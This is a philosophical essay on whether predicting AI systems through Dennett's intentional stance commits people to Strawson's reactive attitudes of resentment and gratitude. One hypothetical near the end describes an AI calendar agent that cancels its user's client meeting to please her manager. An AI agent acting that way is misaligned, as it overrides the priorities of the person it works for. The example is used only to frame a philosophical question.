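# Dennett's and Strawson's stances toward AI systems

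## What did Dennett and Strawson mean by their stances?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) and the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1919–2006) each described a choice that people make in dealing with others. In Dennett's account, someone can predict what a system will do by reasoning from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires that would be rational for it to have. Strawson was concerned with how people relate to each other. A person can engage with another as someone to resent, thank or forgive, or can view the other as something to manage, treat or avoid.

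In ordinary life, people mostly resent and thank the same adults whose conduct they predict from beliefs and desires. With computer programs, they may do one without the other. Many people now predict what a program will do from what it wants and knows, and some of them also get angry with it or thank it. Whether predicting a program's behavior this way commits anyone to the anger or the thanks depends on exactly what Dennett and Strawson meant.

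The programs discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function. A computer adjusts the function's internal numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the function predicts well which piece of text comes next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, producing a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to work toward a goal someone has set. It takes a step, receives the result as new text, and then takes another step.

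### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained his distinction through the example of a chess player who wants to know a computer opponent's next move.

She could take the physical stance, which means predicting what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would trace the energy of her keystrokes through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be an enormous waste of effort, because a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to follow. People do use the physical stance on computers when something has gone wrong and the cause is easy to find. For example, they can predict that nothing will happen when you type because the machine isn't plugged in. It is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown, except in devices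 designed to fail after a certain time.

If she knows the program, she can take the design stance instead. She works through the program's instructions herself to find the move they yield, assuming that every part does its job. She doesn't need to know what the parts are made of. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This prediction holds only while the clock works. If the clock has been pumped full of liquid helium, the predictor has to go back to physics.

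In the third stance, the intentional stance, the player works out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. She assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so her prediction will fail wherever a flaw in the program keeps it from finding the best move. The word "intentional" comes from the philosopher Franz Brentano and refers to the way beliefs and desires are about things. It does not mean "deliberate". Dennett called anything whose behaviour we can successfully predict this way an intentional system.

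Each move up from physics saves labour but requires an extra assumption. Sometimes there is no real alternative to making it. Dennett (1973) recounted in *Mechanism and Responsibility* that in the early days of computer chess, a programmer could play against his own program and exploit flaws he knew he had left in it. He lost this advantage once programs improved themselves. He still understood the principles but could no longer work out from them what the program would do, so like any other player he had to ask what a sensible opponent would play. The developers of a language model are in a similar position from the outset, because the training process sets the numbers inside it, rather than a programmer choosing them one by one.

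Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. A chess player who refuses to treat the computer as a rational opponent isn't mistaken about what it is, but she will lose to it. The same person can take the intentional stance while playing, the design stance while revising the program and the physical stance while repairing the hardware, without contradicting herself.

In 1971 Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether a machine really has beliefs. He defined an intentional system as a thing one can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of a computer's beliefs or of its "information-store". Ten years later he held that being reliably and amply predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. He excluded objects such as lecterns because ascribing beliefs to them adds no predictive power. A lectern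 behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but everyone already knew it would stay put. With people, animals and chess computers, the ascription adds a great deal of predictive power, and often no other method is practical. Dennett also insisted that while anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

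### One prediction, step by step

*True Believers* gives a recipe for intentional prediction and a one-line example of a chess computer that does not capture a knight. Suppose the machine can take the human player's knight, but doing so would open a line of play in which it loses a rook, a more valuable piece.

The player first decides to treat the machine as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The machine has registered every move so far, so she assumes it has true beliefs about where its own rook is and believes that the knight can be captured. She also assumes it believes what follows from these facts, at least where that bears on the next move. Otherwise she could not rule out the machine doing something utterly stupid given what it knows, and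 so could not predict its move. The rule allows false beliefs, but each needs an explanation of how it arose, such as an illusion or a lie that the believer had reason to trust.

Next, we attribute desires to the system, again choosing the ones it ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, while for a chess program they start with checkmate and include whatever helps achieve it, such as winning pieces and protecting its own. We then predict what the system will do by reasoning from its beliefs and desires. For example, if an agent would rather keep a rook than win a knight, and believes that capturing the knight will lose it the rook, we predict that it will leave the knight alone.

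The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as evidence of weakness comes in. If this machine has taken bait in earlier games whenever the punishment was more than a few moves away, the player should lower her estimate of its foresight and expect the capture after all. Chess players treat new human opponents the same way, assuming sensible replies and then looking for weaknesses. Dennett thought it would be foolhardy to start from the opposite assumption.

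Sometimes the stance needs so many adjustments that it is no longer worth keeping. Dennett borrowed the example of a wasp, *Sphex*, whose behaviour looks sensible. She drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the mouth and goes in to inspect again. In one trial she did this forty times. An observer who has seen this will predict her behaviour better from the fixed routine than by attributing beliefs about crickets to her.

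When the intentional stance works, it requires very little data. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will run without having studied mice in mazes. The predictions are often coarse, though. In a typical chess position, the stance may not identify a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

In this procedure, the player never needed to know whether the machine bore her good or ill will, which is the question Strawson built his account around.

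### The trodden hand

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture to the British Academy, Strawson (1962) compared two injuries. Somebody might tread on my hand by accident while trying to help me, or tread on it in contemptuous disregard of my existence or out of a wish to hurt me. The pain may be just as sharp in both cases, but only the second will normally arouse a certain kind and degree of resentment. Similarly, I am grateful to someone who meant to do me good, but not to someone whose plans for something else happened to benefit me.

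The difference lies in the quality of will that the action expresses, which is one person's regard, malice or indifference toward another. Strawson called responses to this quality of will reactive attitudes. His central examples are resentment and gratitude, but he also listed forgiveness, hurt feelings and the love that two adults feel for each other. Forgiveness shows how much interaction between people these attitudes involve. A person who asks for forgiveness admits that their conduct deserved resentment and disowns the attitude behind it, and the person who forgives accepts that disavowal and gives up the resentment.

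Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, uses a broken bag strap to distinguish reactive attitudes from other emotions. If the strap on a reliable old bag snaps, its owner may be disappointed but does not feel betrayed, though she may well feel betrayed if she learns that somebody cut it on purpose, with her in mind. Frustration, relief and disappointment don't require that anyone willed the event, so a user whose program deletes a day's work can be extremely frustrated without holding any reactive attitude toward it.

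Strawson thought that the reactive attitudes rest on a demand for some degree of good will from the people we deal with, and that how much we demand depends on the relationship. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, illustrates this with a passenger who steps on your toe in a crowded bus, and then asks you to imagine that the passenger is your spouse. Strawson also used the word "expectation" for this demand, by which he meant requiring good will from people rather than predicting it. You can be certain that a colleague will be rude at the next meeting and still resent the rudeness, because the colleague owed you better. Dennett's player only predicts what the machine will do, so if it plays an unexpected move, she was wrong about the machine, but it has not let her down.

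People make the demand on behalf of others as well as themselves. A bystander who sees the hand trodden on feels indignation, which Strawson described as resentment on another's behalf, and the person who trod on it may feel guilt, remorse or shame. He thought human nature connects these responses, so that they persist or disappear together. Someone who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignant for anyone else would be a kind of moral solipsist.

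### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can make it inappropriate to resent an injury. The first kind concerns the act. Someone who says "He didn't know", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative" is asking the injured party to see that this injury expressed no ill will. The person who caused it remains as open to resentment as anyone else if he later injures someone out of spite. The second kind concerns the agent. Someone who says "He's only a child" or "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" is asking the injured party to stop making the ordinary demand for goodwill on him, and so to set aside the whole range of reactive attitudes. Sometimes the suspension is temporary, as with a man who "wasn't himself" or who acted under post-hypnotic suggestion.

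The usual names for the two sorts of plea, excuses and exemptions, come from the later literature, not from Strawson. Mason calls both excusing conditions. One of her examples shows how an excuse can grow into an exemption. If a stranger stamps on your foot and you learn that the movement was a symptom of Tourette syndrome, that excuses the stamp. But if you came to regard everything he did that way, as something that merely happens, you would have stopped treating him as someone who could wrong you.

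That outlook, taken up without reserve, is what Strawson called the objective attitude. To adopt it toward a human being is to see him as an object of policy or treatment, as someone to take precautions against, to handle, cure or train. Its opposite is the participant attitude, the involvement of people who are open to one another's resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. (Later writers often say "objective stance" and "participant stance".)

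Strawson allowed that the objective attitude may include repulsion, fear, pity and even some kinds of love. A nurse can pity a violent patient, fear him and be fond of him while thinking only about how to manage him. But the attitude cannot include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger or the mutual love between adults. Strawson wrote that you can fight a person whom you view in this way, but you cannot quarrel with him. He therefore distinguished emotions by whether they respond to another person's will, not by how strong they are.

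People can take the objective attitude toward normal adults as well as the deranged, for a while, as a refuge from the strains of a relationship, as an aid to policy, or from curiosity. Strawson thought that human beings cannot keep this up for long with people they live among. He also admitted that his opposition between the objective and participant attitudes was crude. Parents treat a small child with a mixture of the two, training it at one moment and reproaching it the next, and the mixture changes as the child becomes able to take a real part in the relationship. In such cases, he wrote, "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". His scheme therefore has room for a being that is only partly subject to attitudes like resentment, though his example is a child growing into an adult human.

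### When resentment fits

Philosophers today would say an excuse shows that resentment is unfitting. An attitude is fitting when its object has the features the attitude presents it as having. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider is unfitting, even if the fear persists. Resentment presents an injury as a display of ill will or disregard, so it fits the man who stamped on the hand but not the man who stumbled.

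Whether an attitude is fitting is a separate question from whether it is useful. A show of anger may well get a lazy contractor moving even though he has done nothing wrong, and an employee who resents a malicious boss may lose her job for it. Mason reports that the philosopher Stephen Darwall gave the name "Strawson's Point" to the idea that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that he deserves it.

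Strawson would have disliked some of this vocabulary. He spoke freely of attitudes as appropriate or inappropriate, but he dismissed the "intuition of fittingness" as "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". He was criticizing some defenders of free will who held that human choices are exempt from ordinary causation. When asked why this exemption should make punishment just, they could only reply that they intuited the connection. Strawson thought no such intuition was needed. In his view, people can always ask, within the practice of resenting and forgiving, whether a particular resentment of a particular person is justified, but the practice as a whole comes with human society and has no foundation outside itself.

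The inside question is the one that matters for machines. A user's resentment toward a program shows only that the feeling comes easily to her. Her resentment would be fitting only if the program had displayed something like ill will or disregard, and the strength of her feeling isn't evidence that it did.

### Responsibility in a world of causes

Neither Dennett nor Strawson was mainly concerned with machines in his essays on responsibility. Strawson was writing about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, though he said he did not know what the thesis was. Those he called pessimists held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame or punishment. The optimists replied that blame and punishment are justified anyway, because they regulate behaviour in socially useful ways. Strawson thought the optimists' conclusion was better but their reason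 for it was poor, because they described punishment entirely in terms of policy and control, as though everyone took the objective attitude toward every offender. He thought this left out the resentment and indignation that give blame its meaning.

Strawson then argued that determinism could not lead us to abandon those attitudes. It would not excuse every injury, since that would require universal good will, with nobody ever meaning any harm. It would not exempt every person either, because not everyone can be abnormal. He also found it practically inconceivable that believing in determinism would lead creatures like us to view everyone objectively all the time. If by some miracle people could choose, he added, the rational choice would depend on what human life stood to gain or lose, not on whether determinism was true.

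Part of this argument fails, as Strawson eventually acknowledged. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, discusses a little-read exchange from 1995 between Strawson and the philosopher Rajendra Prasad. The 1962 argument was that resentment is inappropriate if an excuse or exemption holds, that determinism does not imply that any excuse or exemption holds, and that determinism therefore does not make resentment inappropriate. Prasad pointed out that the conclusion does not follow, since determinism might make resentment inappropriate by itself. Adding the premise that only Strawson's excuses and exemptions make resentment inappropriate would repair the logic, but it would assume what he set out to prove. After conceding this, Strawson argued directly that a person acts freely if, among other things, he is under no overwhelming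 compulsion, has the means and opportunity to do otherwise, and knows what he is doing, and that none of this conflicts with every event having a cause.

The concession matters for any new kind of agent. Strawson's list gives the reasons human beings have for not resenting one another, and no one has shown that it is complete. Resenting a program might therefore be inappropriate even though a program is neither a child nor a person with schizophrenia.

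Writing in 1973, Dennett saw mechanism, rather than determinism, as the main threat to responsibility. Mechanism is the kind of explanation that works for motors and galaxies, and it was beginning to be applied to the brain. Suppose an apparently well-aimed kick turns out to come from an epileptic discharge. Once a doctor explains this, we no longer explain the kick by the person's aims and reasons, and we no longer blame them for it. It seems that a complete science of the brain would remove reasons and blame from every action in the same way, even if some randomness remained.

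Dennett replied that such examples mislead because they are cases of breakdown. He imagined someone asking whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Normally we would do the multiplication and say yes. If the questioner adds that he has just dropped the machine, we can no longer assume that it calculates correctly, so we have to look at the works. But we haven't denied that it calculates correctly, and the inspection may show that the circuits are sound and the machine will print 108. That answer is still correct even though it has a full physical explanation. Similarly, a person's act can have a complete mechanical history and still be a reasonable response to what she knew and wanted.

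The intentional stance survives the progress of brain science, and Dennett needed it to, because he thought holding anyone responsible required it. But it was not enough on its own, so he placed a fourth stance above it, the personal stance, which adds moral commitment. He judged Strawson's contrast between participation and objectivity to be much the same distinction as his own.

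## Is Strawson's objective attitude the same as Dennett's design or physical stance?

Dennett takes Strawson's objective attitude to mean predicting a person from his physics or his design, so anyone who predicts from beliefs and desires has already given up that attitude. On this reading, a user who predicts a chatbot from what it wants and knows has taken a step toward resenting and thanking it. But if Dennett is wrong, she can treat the chatbot as an agent when she predicts it and still regard it purely as something to manage.

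### Dennett's case

Watson (1982) reprinted *Freedom and Resentment* and *Mechanism and Responsibility* together in *Free Will*. Dennett discusses Strawson's remark that the objective attitude can include pity and some kinds of love, and in an aside he glosses that attitude as "my design or physical stances". He doesn't argue for the gloss separately, but other parts of his essay show why it seemed natural to him.

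Dennett extended the presumption of rationality from chess to everyday life. If a new acquaintance does something unexpected, we first look for an outside explanation, such as that he didn't hear us or doesn't know English. With a few people, so many predictions fail that we give up on the intentional stance. If we have meanwhile learned a lot about how such a person responds, we may be able to predict him from those patterns, which Dennett counted as taking the design stance.

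Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who manipulates an obsessively counter-suggestive patient, who does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. Suppose the attendant wants the patient to eat. She tells him to leave his food alone, and he eats it. She has used a known connection between what he hears and what he does, without giving him a reason to eat or asking what it would be sensible for him to do given his beliefs. Dennett thought anyone watching would see something radically unlike normal dealings between people. Strawson would surely have agreed, since this is a plain case of handling someone.

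Parts of Strawson's essay also support equating the objective attitude with the design or physical stance. When Strawson describes taking the objective attitude toward a normal adult, he speaks of concentrating on "how he works". Many of his examples are people whose reason has failed, and Dennett expected the intentional stance to fail with such people.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett came close to Dennett's reading in a different way. Strawson replied to Bennett's 1980 essay *Accountability* that most of it set out his own position so well that he had little to add. In a revised version, *Accountability (II)*, Bennett (2008) suggested that the core of the objective attitude is inquiry into how something is structured or functions. The physical stance predicts from structure and the design stance from function, so on Bennett's definition the objective attitude looks very much like Dennett's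 two lower stances.

### Negotiating with someone viewed objectively

Dennett equated Strawson's objective attitude with the design or physical stance, but a sentence of Strawson's that he had quoted in full a page earlier poses a problem for this. Strawson says that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you can still fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you cannot reason with him. He adds that you could at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him, but he doesn't say the same of negotiating.

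Suppose a man is holding two clerks hostage in a bank and demanding a car. A police negotiator works out that he wants to get away and believes the police will storm the building at dawn. She predicts that he will release one clerk if he thinks it will delay the assault, so she offers him that trade. She is using Dennett's intentional stance. Yet she may also take Strawson's objective attitude toward the man, feeling no resentment, making no appeal to his conscience, and regarding him throughout as a danger she has to end with nobody hurt.

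A defender of Dennett could reply that the negotiator is only triggering responses, like the attendant in the asylum. But the attendant relies on a long record of how one patient responds, and the negotiator has no such record. Her offer works only because the man understands it and wants the delay. If he learned that the assault was never planned, he would have no reason to want a delay, and she would expect him to keep the clerk. The attendant's trick doesn't depend in this way on what the patient has reason to believe.

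Mason, in *Reactivity and Refuge*, takes negotiation in this sense to mean offering someone incentives, as opposed to pressing a claim that he ought to recognise. She imagines that you are standing on her hand. She could demand that you get off, because you have no right to be there. She could also pay you to move, describe her pain so vividly that you move to relieve your own distress, or lift your foot off. She asks you to recognise her authority only if she makes the demand. Of the other three methods, only lifting your foot bypasses your mind, since the payment works through what you want and the description works through your distress at her pain. Mason also points out that someone who adopts the objective attitude can still give weight to the other person's preferences, and so doesn't reduce him to a thing.

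Bennett's essay contains a similar case, which counts against his own definition. He discusses a theory of responsibility, associated with the philosopher Moritz Schlick, on which blame and punishment are pressures we apply to people to change what they do later. Bennett says this way of dealing with people demands the objective attitude. But he explains that the pressures work by making someone think that an act will probably have an unwelcome result, which may affect his decision. To apply such a pressure well, an official has to know what the offender would find unwelcome and whether he will believe the threat, so she has to treat him as an intentional system. The theory exempts babies and the insane because threats don't work on them, so it applies mostly to people whose behavior we predict from their beliefs and desires.

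Dennett's equation doesn't always hold even in the clinic, where it looks safest. Strawson thought we naturally view some people objectively, including the neurotic who acts out unconscious purposes. Dennett imagined a similar patient, whose paralysis has a psychological origin, and distinguished two explanations of it. A belief or desire might merely have caused the paralysis, as worry might cause an ulcer. Or the patient might have wanted to be paralysed, because he wished to have people wait on him and thought his relatives ought to feel guilty. Dennett classed the second explanation as purely intentional, because it makes the paralysis reasonable given what the patient wants and believes. A therapist who accepts it may still view the patient objectively, entirely as someone to cure.

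Dennett had also argued that predicting something as a rational agent and making a moral commitment to it are separate choices, and he criticised Strawson for conflating them. This should have led him to reject the equation of the objective attitude with the design or physical stance. If the choices are separate, someone can take the intentional stance without any moral commitment, as a chess player does toward her opponent. She isn't in the participant attitude, because nothing in the game requires her to resent or thank anyone. If the objective attitude were the design or physical stance, she wouldn't be in that attitude either. Strawson's contrast would then have no place for her, although his description of the objective attitude fits her well.

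### Three stances and two attitudes

If the stances and the attitudes answer different questions, it should be possible to combine them. There are six combinations.

| How someone predicts | With the objective attitude | With the participant attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stance | A surgeon works out which part of a patient's brain is setting off his seizures | Empty, unless the intentional stance is added |
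| Design stance | An attendant steers a patient by his known pattern of responses | A woman knows from long experience that her husband will forget their anniversary, and resents it when he does |
| Intentional stance | A negotiator works out what a hostage-taker will accept | A man expects a friend to keep her promise to help him move house, and resents it when she goes to a party instead |

The three cases in the objective column are straightforward. Dennett gave surgery for epileptic seizures as one of the few areas where anyone knows enough about a person's body to predict behaviour from it. Nobody resents a seizure, and the surgeon is trying to stop it.

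It is harder to find a case that combines the physical stance with the participant attitude. A scientist might predict, from the state of her brother's brain, exactly which sounds he will make at dinner, and those sounds might be an insult. She could resent it, since a remark can have a complete physical explanation and still be spiteful. But the physics alone lets her predict only the sounds. To resent them, she has to understand that her brother knew what the words meant and wanted to hurt her, so she is also using the intentional stance. Dennett made the general point when he called the intentional stance a precondition of any moral stance.

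People do combine the participant attitude with design-stance predictions, but they also need the intentional stance to do so. In a footnote, Dennett considers a chess player who predicts that her opponent will forget about a knight as soon as she moves her queen. Such predictions rest on loose generalisations about human weakness, and Dennett thought they would become design- or physical-stance predictions if anyone made them rigorous. The wife in the table similarly predicts from a pattern that her husband will forget the anniversary, but she resents him because she thinks forgetting it shows how little he cares.

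Dennett is therefore half right to equate the objective attitude with the design and physical stances. Someone who takes only those stances toward a thing sees nothing that it would be appropriate to resent or thank, and so takes the objective attitude toward it. But it doesn't follow that everyone who takes the objective attitude is limited to those stances.

Anger at a car looks like a counterexample even to the half that is right. A driver whose car won't start may kick the tyre in anger even though she knows that the battery went flat in the cold. Strawson listed anger among the feelings that the objective attitude excludes, so the driver seems to have a participant attitude toward something she explains by physics.

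The driver may only be frustrated. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Hieronymi classes frustration as an objective attitude, which would put the driver in the objective column with the surgeon. She may blame the car only as the cause of her trouble, as Bennett notes people do when they blame a faulty compass for an accident. But she may really feel, for a second or two, that the car has chosen this morning to spite her. In that case she resents it, but she has also begun to ascribe a wish to it, even though she then phones a mechanic. Her resentment is real but unfitting, because a flat battery shows no ill will.

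Dennett remarked that one can look after an automobile "in a bath of sentiment", and he compared this to a gardener's concern for his flowers and a miser's for his coins. He denied that such concern amounts to moral commitment, because the gardener and the miser do not take the intentional stance toward what they love. Strawson had already allowed that the objective attitude can include tender feelings, so the car owner, the gardener and the miser can all hold it.

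### Humanity and intelligence

Dennett used the car example to object to a contrast he found in Strawson. Strawson had written that there is a tension in us between the participant attitude and the objective attitude, and that one is tempted to call it a tension between our humanity and our intelligence. Dennett thought this contrast was mistaken because it associates the mechanistic stances with cold intelligence and the intentional stance with emotion. On his view, a chess player can be coldly rational about her opponent's plans, and a motorist can be sentimental about a car.

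The examples are good, but Strawson did not make the error. In his next sentence he wrote that to say this "would be to distort both notions". Dennett quoted that sentence too, and presented his own objection as an account of where the distortion lies.

In a footnote, Strawson asks whether we would be nearer to being purely rational creatures if the objective attitude dominated our relations with other people. He thinks this might be said, but adds that it would not necessarily be rational to choose to become more purely rational than we are. So he did see some link between objectivity and reason, which gives Dennett a little more to object to. But the footnote is about how people relate to one another. He doesn't claim there that a purely rational creature would stop explaining its neighbours by what they want and believe, and if it did, it would predict them very badly.

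Dennett's own examples are a bigger problem for equating the objective attitude with the design or physical stance. If a chess player can take the intentional stance with complete detachment, then detachment doesn't show that someone is using a lower stance. Near the end of his essay, Dennett observes that until recently the only effective way to get people to do what you wanted was to treat them as persons. You could threaten, torture, trick, misinform or bribe them, but these forms of control at least exploited their rationality. Hypnosis, brainwashing and brain surgery were making other methods available. Someone who blackmails an official treats him as a person only in the sense that she relies on his reasoning. She is also trying to control him, and "control" is one of the words Strawson used to describe the objective attitude.

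### What makes a stance or an attitude correct

Dennett's theory doesn't specify what a prediction is for, so a doctor and a poisoner may reason in the same way about what a patient will agree to swallow. Strawson's attitudes are compatible with any method of prediction. A stance, unlike an attitude, can also fail by producing a wrong prediction.

Dennett judged the intentional stance pragmatically, by how well it predicts behaviour. Strawson's exemptions depend on whether a person is capable of ordinary adult relationships. The two tests can give different results. If a two-year-old wants a biscuit and sees his father leave the room, his beliefs and desires make it easy to predict that he will take one, yet nobody should resent him as they would an adult thief. A good poker player is hard to predict, but the other players can rightly resent her if she cheats.

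Strawson called the objective attitude a "resource" that we can use even toward normal, mature people, so incapacity is not the only reason for taking it up. Bagnoli (2021) builds on this remark in *The objective stance and the boundary problem* and divides the reasons into two groups. Some concern the person viewed. For example, it would be unfair to resent a man for something he did under compulsion, and viewing him objectively protects him from demands he could not meet. Other reasons concern the viewer, who may want to protect herself or gain an advantage over a political opponent. Neither group has much to do with predictive success. A politician who dismisses a rival as a mere obstacle will usually still want to know what the rival intends.

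Bennett and Bagnoli disagree about whether the objective attitude can wrong anyone. Bennett held that it is never wrong in itself to give up one's reactive feelings and look at a person, in a spirit of inquiry, as a natural object. Bagnoli argues that withholding those feelings without good reason is wrong because it unilaterally removes a standing the other person was entitled to. Much of the dispute arises because they understand the attitude differently. A person who privately wonders what childhood made her colleague so rude does him no obvious injury, but he loses something if she stops listening to his complaints because she has decided that they are only symptoms. Strawson's account, with its talk of managing and handling, includes both kinds of conduct, so Bagnoli's worry applies to it even if Bennett is right about inquiry.

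In later work Strawson gave a different answer to what makes a standpoint correct. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he came to hold that moral values are real from the standpoint of people involved with one another, but are only data about behaviour from an external standpoint. He compared this to a table, which is smooth and hard to someone touching it and a mass of moving particles to a physicist. The reviewer objected that the table doesn't require contrasting standpoints. Dennett could have made a similar objection about his chess computer, which has the same circuits and plays the same game however the player predicts its moves.

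### Choosing and combining them

Dennett presented the choice of stance as one we can make freely and with little to lose. We can also choose Strawson's objective attitude, but we lose something when we take it toward people we are close to.

Mason agrees with Strawson that a relationship is in danger when one partner keeps using the objective attitude as a refuge. She argues that this is because the partner who retreats stops recognising the other's "authorial power", the power to give one's own behaviour a certain range of meaning. Suppose a man's sarcasm wears his wife down until she decides to treat it as a symptom of stress, which makes it hurt less. When he apologises, she treats the apology as a sign that the stress has eased, and he can no longer make it count as an apology. She may still know what he believes and wants, but Mason's point is about whether she lets him give meaning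 to his behaviour, and no choice among Dennett's three stances captures that.

People have less choice about taking the participant attitude than the objective one. A person can decide to study someone who has offended her, but she can't decide to resent him because it would be useful. Bennett wrote that there cannot be contrived or judicious resentment, although people can adopt policies about where in life to restrain such feelings. By contrast, a player who needs the intentional stance to win a game can start using it at will.

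Dennett and Strawson each thought that human beings could not completely give up one side of their distinction, and equating the two distinctions led Dennett to treat these as the same conclusion. He reported a near consensus, in which he included Strawson, that nobody can view everything mechanistically, because holding any view of the world means having beliefs and intentions, and so regarding at least oneself as a rational agent. Strawson does seem to rule out viewing everyone objectively, as Tamler Sommers notes, but for a different reason. Shabo, in *Incompatibilism and Personal Relationships*, reads him as arguing that exclusive objectivity is incompatible with ordinary personal relationships. Dennett's argument doesn't establish this, since a hermit who regarded himself and everyone else as rational agents, but never resented or thanked anybody, would fully meet its requirement.

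Dennett's stances also combine more easily than Strawson's attitudes, since someone can accept both a physical and an intentional prediction of the same move. Strawson wrote that his two attitudes are "not altogether exclusive of each other" even in a single situation, but are profoundly opposed. He gave the example of a psychoanalyst, who suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient so that people will later have less need to suspend them.

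Bennett tried to explain why resentment and the objective attitude are opposed. He argued that when we think hard about what caused an insult, our resentment tends to fade, whether we conclude that the causes made the insult inevitable or that it was partly chance. We then mistake the loss of the feeling for a discovery that the offender was not to blame. Bennett tentatively suggested that resentment prepares us to deal with a person, while the objective attitude prepares us for inquiry, and that it is hard to prepare for both at once. He conceded that some people report feeling both together.

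His explanation works best for inquiry into mechanism. A man plotting revenge may spend weeks working out what his enemy wants, fears and will believe, and be furious the whole time. Intentional prediction doesn't seem to cool resentment the way thinking about brain tumours or childhoods does. Dennett's equation may be tempting because the lower stances tend to push people toward the objective attitude, even though people can adopt it without them.

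In the introduction to his anthology, Watson describes a reaction that fits neither of Strawson's attitudes neatly. While watching a television documentary about an American Nazi, he loathed the man and would gladly have seen him dead. He was sure this response was reactive, but he did not regard the man as a member of the moral community or as someone with whom he could have a moral conversation. On Strawson's account, seeing the man this way should have weakened Watson's hatred, but it made him detest the man more.

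## Does ascribing beliefs and desires to a system commit one to resentment or gratitude?

Suppose Ana lets an AI agent manage her calendar. It moves her meetings whenever her manager asks for time, so she predicts its behavior by saying that it wants to please her manager and believes her own meetings can wait. Then, as she expected, it cancels her appointment with an important client. Does ascribing this desire and belief to the agent commit her to resenting it?

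That depends on what "commit" means. The commitment might be logical, meaning that Ana would contradict herself if she ascribed beliefs and desires to the program but denied that it could wrong her. It might concern fittingness, meaning that her resentment would be fitting if those ascriptions are true. It might be psychological, meaning that once she starts thinking about what the program wants, she can't help getting angry with it. Or it might be practical, meaning that she couldn't go on dealing with the program without treating it as something that can wrong her.

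The answer can be yes in one sense and no in another, since a feeling may be irresistible and still unfitting.

### Dennett's two choices

Dennett's argument in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, an essay in Watson's anthology, is mainly about the logical sense. He directed it at Strawson and at the British brain scientist Donald MacKay, who had distinguished the "personal aspect" of a system from its "mechanical aspect" and held that we decide, rather than discover, which one to deal with. In a 1962 passage that Dennett quotes, MacKay wrote that once we deal with a living human body, which he calls Joe, at the personal level, Joe has claims on us and we have claims on him. We can't rightly tamper with his brain or feel free to dismantle his body. He has become "one of us" because of the kind of interaction he can sustain with us, whatever his brain is made of.

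Dennett thought that MacKay had treated two choices as one, and that Strawson had done much the same. The first choice, to stop predicting a system mechanically and take the intentional stance, has no moral dimension. A programmer who starts treating her chess program as a sensible opponent has only changed her method of prediction. She does nothing monstrous if she takes the computer apart after the game, and Dennett said the same about dismantling a robot with whom one has long conversations.

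The other choice is to make a moral commitment to the system and so view it as a person, which Dennett called the personal stance. He allowed that someone who had already taken the intentional stance might often find this "psychologically irresistible", but insisted that the two stances were "logically distinct".

Dennett's best example is a hunter who stalks a tiger by thinking about what he would do if someone were hunting him, and so takes the intentional stance, perhaps very effectively. Dennett admitted that we feel some urge to disapprove of hunting any creature wily enough to deserve this treatment, but he thought it would be hard to show that the hunter was immoral or inconsistent. Many people now would call the hunter immoral, but they would think just as badly of one who dug a pit and waited, so they aren't objecting that he predicted the tiger from its beliefs without also taking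 a moral attitude toward it.

The robot is a weaker example, because anyone who thinks long conversations are evidence of a mind will also think dismantling the robot might be monstrous. Dennett simply asserts that it isn't. His argument doesn't need the robot, though, because one consistent case is enough to show that there is no entailment.

These examples are all about what people owe to the thing they are predicting, whereas resentment is about what it owes to them. MacKay's Joe had claims in both directions, but one can exist without the other. A farmer may believe that he owes his cows decent treatment without believing that a cow wrongs him when she kicks him. If the tiger in Dennett's example doubled back and mauled the hunter, he could still believe that it was hungry and that it had known he was behind the rock. He could feel terror and pain but no resentment, without contradicting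 himself. So ascribing beliefs and desires to something doesn't commit one to resenting it either.

### Was MacKay confused?

MacKay's other writings suggest that he kept the two choices further apart than Dennett's quotation implies. *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953), a lecture from November 1952, describes a printing machine with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It would pick each word at random, but with odds that depended on the words before it, so that after "eaten my" a word for food would be more likely than a word for something inedible. In principle, the machine could learn these odds from enough English text. Language models now do something similar on a vastly larger scale.

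MacKay argued that a more elaborate machine of this sort could pass any test for a mind that anyone could specify. He thought it would then be sensible to describe our dealings with it in personal language. He was willing to talk about a machine's purposes, but he gave the Scottish verdict of "Not proven" on whether it could ever be fully human, and he recommended agnosticism about whether it would be conscious.

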